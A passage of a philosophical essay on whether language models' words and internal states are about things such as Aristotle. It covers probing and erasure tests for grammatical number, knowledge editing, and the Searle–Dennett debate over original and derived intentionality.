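| Function-based | A history of selection for dealing with Aristotle | The word probably qualifies, while the states may do so after training that rewards truth | An exact copy that arose by chance would have no content |
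| Conceptual role | The right connections with other words and thoughts | Largely met, if the model really infers | The same connections could fit a different Aristotle |
| Interpretationist | Behaviour that beliefs and intentions explain well | Met to the extent that the model's answers are stable | Explaining behaviour may not be enough for a real belief |
| Experience-based | Conscious experience | Unknown for the states, though the word has derived content | Beliefs seem to persist without experience |

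Each of these theories is compatible with the written sentence being about Aristotle, at least for the student who reads it. They differ much more on the model's internal states.

### Testing a state for singular and plural

Theories of content that appeal to causes and functions have led to practical tests. Millière and Buckner illustrate these tests with grammatical number. For an internal state to represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, it must carry that information, the model must use the information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the number.

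To find out whether the state carries the information, researchers record it for many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural. They then train a simple program called a probe to tell the two apart. One common probe calculates

$$p(\text{plural}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}}$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers that makes up the state and $w$ is a list of weights that the probe learns. If $w \cdot h$ is 2, the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the subject is plural. If it is −2, the probability is 0.12. The state passes if the probe also works on new sentences.

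The model might carry this information and never use it. Researchers can test for use by erasing the information:

$$h_{\text{erased}} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

The probe now gives 0.50 for every sentence. If the model starts to confuse "is" and "are" but otherwise writes as well as before, it was probably using what the researchers erased.

Suppose the unaltered model then makes a mistake and continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". The probe gives 0.88 for "plural", so the model may have chosen the wrong verb because it had represented the subject wrongly. To check, researchers can subtract twice as much as before:

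$$h_{\text{corrected}} = h - 2\,\frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

This reverses the sign of $w \cdot h$, and the probe now gives 0.12. If the model switches to "is", the researchers have good evidence that a wrong state caused the wrong verb. If it still writes "are", a later step that chooses the verb may be at fault.

But the state may have been right. Perhaps it registers whether there is a plural noun nearby, and "cabinets" is plural. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that the tests need a theory to supply the standard of correctness. On a function-based theory, the state is mistaken when it follows "cabinets", because training preserved it for helping the model match verbs to their subjects. Someone who rejects function-based theories could accept every measurement and say only that the state caused the model's choice of verb.

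Researchers have tried similar methods on facts about the world. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and some of its other statements about the tower changed to match. Later studies of such edits found that many related answers stayed the same, possibly because the old fact was still stored elsewhere in the network.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose further conditions for beliefs. A belief-like state should track the truth, fit logically with the model's other states, work the same way across subjects and guide what the model does. Millière and Buckner describe work in which Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect which statements a model treated as true. When they added "not" to the statements, the probes did worse than chance. The probes may have been detecting something like whether a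 sentence was simple and affirmative. A probe that classifies "Aristotle was born in Stagira" and "Aristotle was not born in Stagira" the same way hasn't found a belief about Aristotle.

### Original and derived intentionality

John Searle thought that a state could pass every test of this kind and still have no intentionality of its own. Besides original and derived intentionality, he described a third case, in which people only talk as if a thing had a mind, as when they say a lawn is thirsty. He argued that if everything that behaves as if it had a mind really had one, almost everything would have a mind, since even a river behaves as if it wanted to reach the sea.

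Keshet defends a similar distinction. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room has only malfunctioned, because the reading means nothing to the thermometer. Keshet groups language models with the thermometer, even those that take in images, arguing that these often make little use of the images and rely on patterns in text. That is a reason to think their connection with the world is poor, but it doesn't show that whatever connection they have is derived, since a person with bad eyesight who relies on what others tell her still has thoughts of her own.

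Dennett attacked the distinction. In 1987 he described an American drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal slug produces that state, the machine has made an error. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where a new owner chooses it because it accepts the quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size and weight. The state is now about quarter-balboas, and entering it for an American quarter would be an error, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought there was no deeper fact about what the state really meant, and that the same is true of people.

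Dennett supported this with a story about a woman who wants to survive in a frozen capsule until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to guard it. The robot must find energy, make plans and negotiate with other robots for centuries, so it develops goals that she never thought of. Searle would call the robot's intentionality derived, because it exists to serve hers. But natural selection built human beings in much the same way, as machines that preserve their genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's intentionality is derived for that reason, ours is derived too.

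Searle's defenders can reasonably reply that natural selection has no thoughts or purposes from which ours could derive. This preserves the claim that human intentionality doesn't come from another mind, but it also makes it harder to deny that a model's states have intentionality of their own, because training is a mechanical process too. No engineer decided which pattern in a network should stand for "plural". Researchers found the pattern afterwards, when it had already been influencing the model's verb forms without anyone interpreting it. A deer warning sign, by contrast, has no effect unless a driver interprets it.

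The line between original and derived intentionality therefore seems to combine several differences. A model's internal states don't depend on interpreters the way a road sign does, but they do depend on the goals of the developers who chose the training, as the robot's states depend on its owner. Keshet also requires that a state mean something *to* the system. Without an independent test for this, the requirement comes close to the experience-based theory.

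Choi (2026) points out in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that a finite rulebook for answering every question in Chinese couldn't list all possible sums, so it would have to contain methods of calculation. Choi holds that wherever there is a standard of correctness, meaning is nothing more than choosing and ordering operations so that they give correct outputs. This challenges Searle's claim that handling symbols is not enough for meaning, but Choi leaves the origin of intentionality for later work. Searle could ask where the standard came from. If people decided that "Stagira" was the correct answer, the meaning still seems to derive from them.

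Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, draws a less absolute distinction that may be more useful. She separates the meaning words get from the speaker's language from the meaning they get from the speaker's beliefs and intentions. She argues that human speech has both, while a model's output has only the first. Her view explains why a model's sentence can mean what it would mean in an encyclopedia, even though it doesn't express anyone's beliefs or intentions as a human author's sentence would. If later research found that models have beliefs and intentions, she would have to revise her conclusion about models, but the distinction would still hold.

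### What evidence could decide

Researchers can test several of the disputed points experimentally. They can compare a model's states before and after later training, and check whether the reward depended on true answers or only on convincing ones. They can alter the state that leads to "Stagira" and see whether the model also changes its answers about which region Aristotle came from. They can check whether it chose Robespierre before it described Marion Starlight, and whether its answers stay the same when someone rewords the question. The results could change what a given theory implies about a model.

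People could agree on every weight in a network and every word of its training text and still disagree about what its states are about. If every text about Aristotle's birthplace mistakenly gave Athens, a base model trained on those texts would probably write "Aristotle was born in Athens". Researchers might trace the answer to an internal state, alter the state and watch the answer change. Theories would still differ on whether the state was wrong about Aristotle or right about what people write. On Butlin's view of training, the state is only supposed to help predict text, and it does that perfectly. An interpretationist could say that the model has a false belief about Aristotle, as a student who had read the same books would. Someone who ties intentionality to experience would deny that the state was right or wrong about anything unless the model was conscious.

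There are still reasons to prefer one theory to another, but they come mostly from outside AI. A theory of reference has to fit the way children learn names, and a theory based on functions has to explain how a frog can be mistaken. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is worse to deny thoughts to Davidson's accidental double or to credit Block's conversation machine with beliefs. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a model that writes "The capital of France is Paris" has said something, and treats the answer as relative to a framework. If no single theory is best for every purpose, what a model's words or states are about may also be relative to a framework. A historian checking the sentence about Stagira needs to know which man the name refers to, while someone worried about what a model thinks needs to know about its states, so they may have good reasons to use different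 theories.
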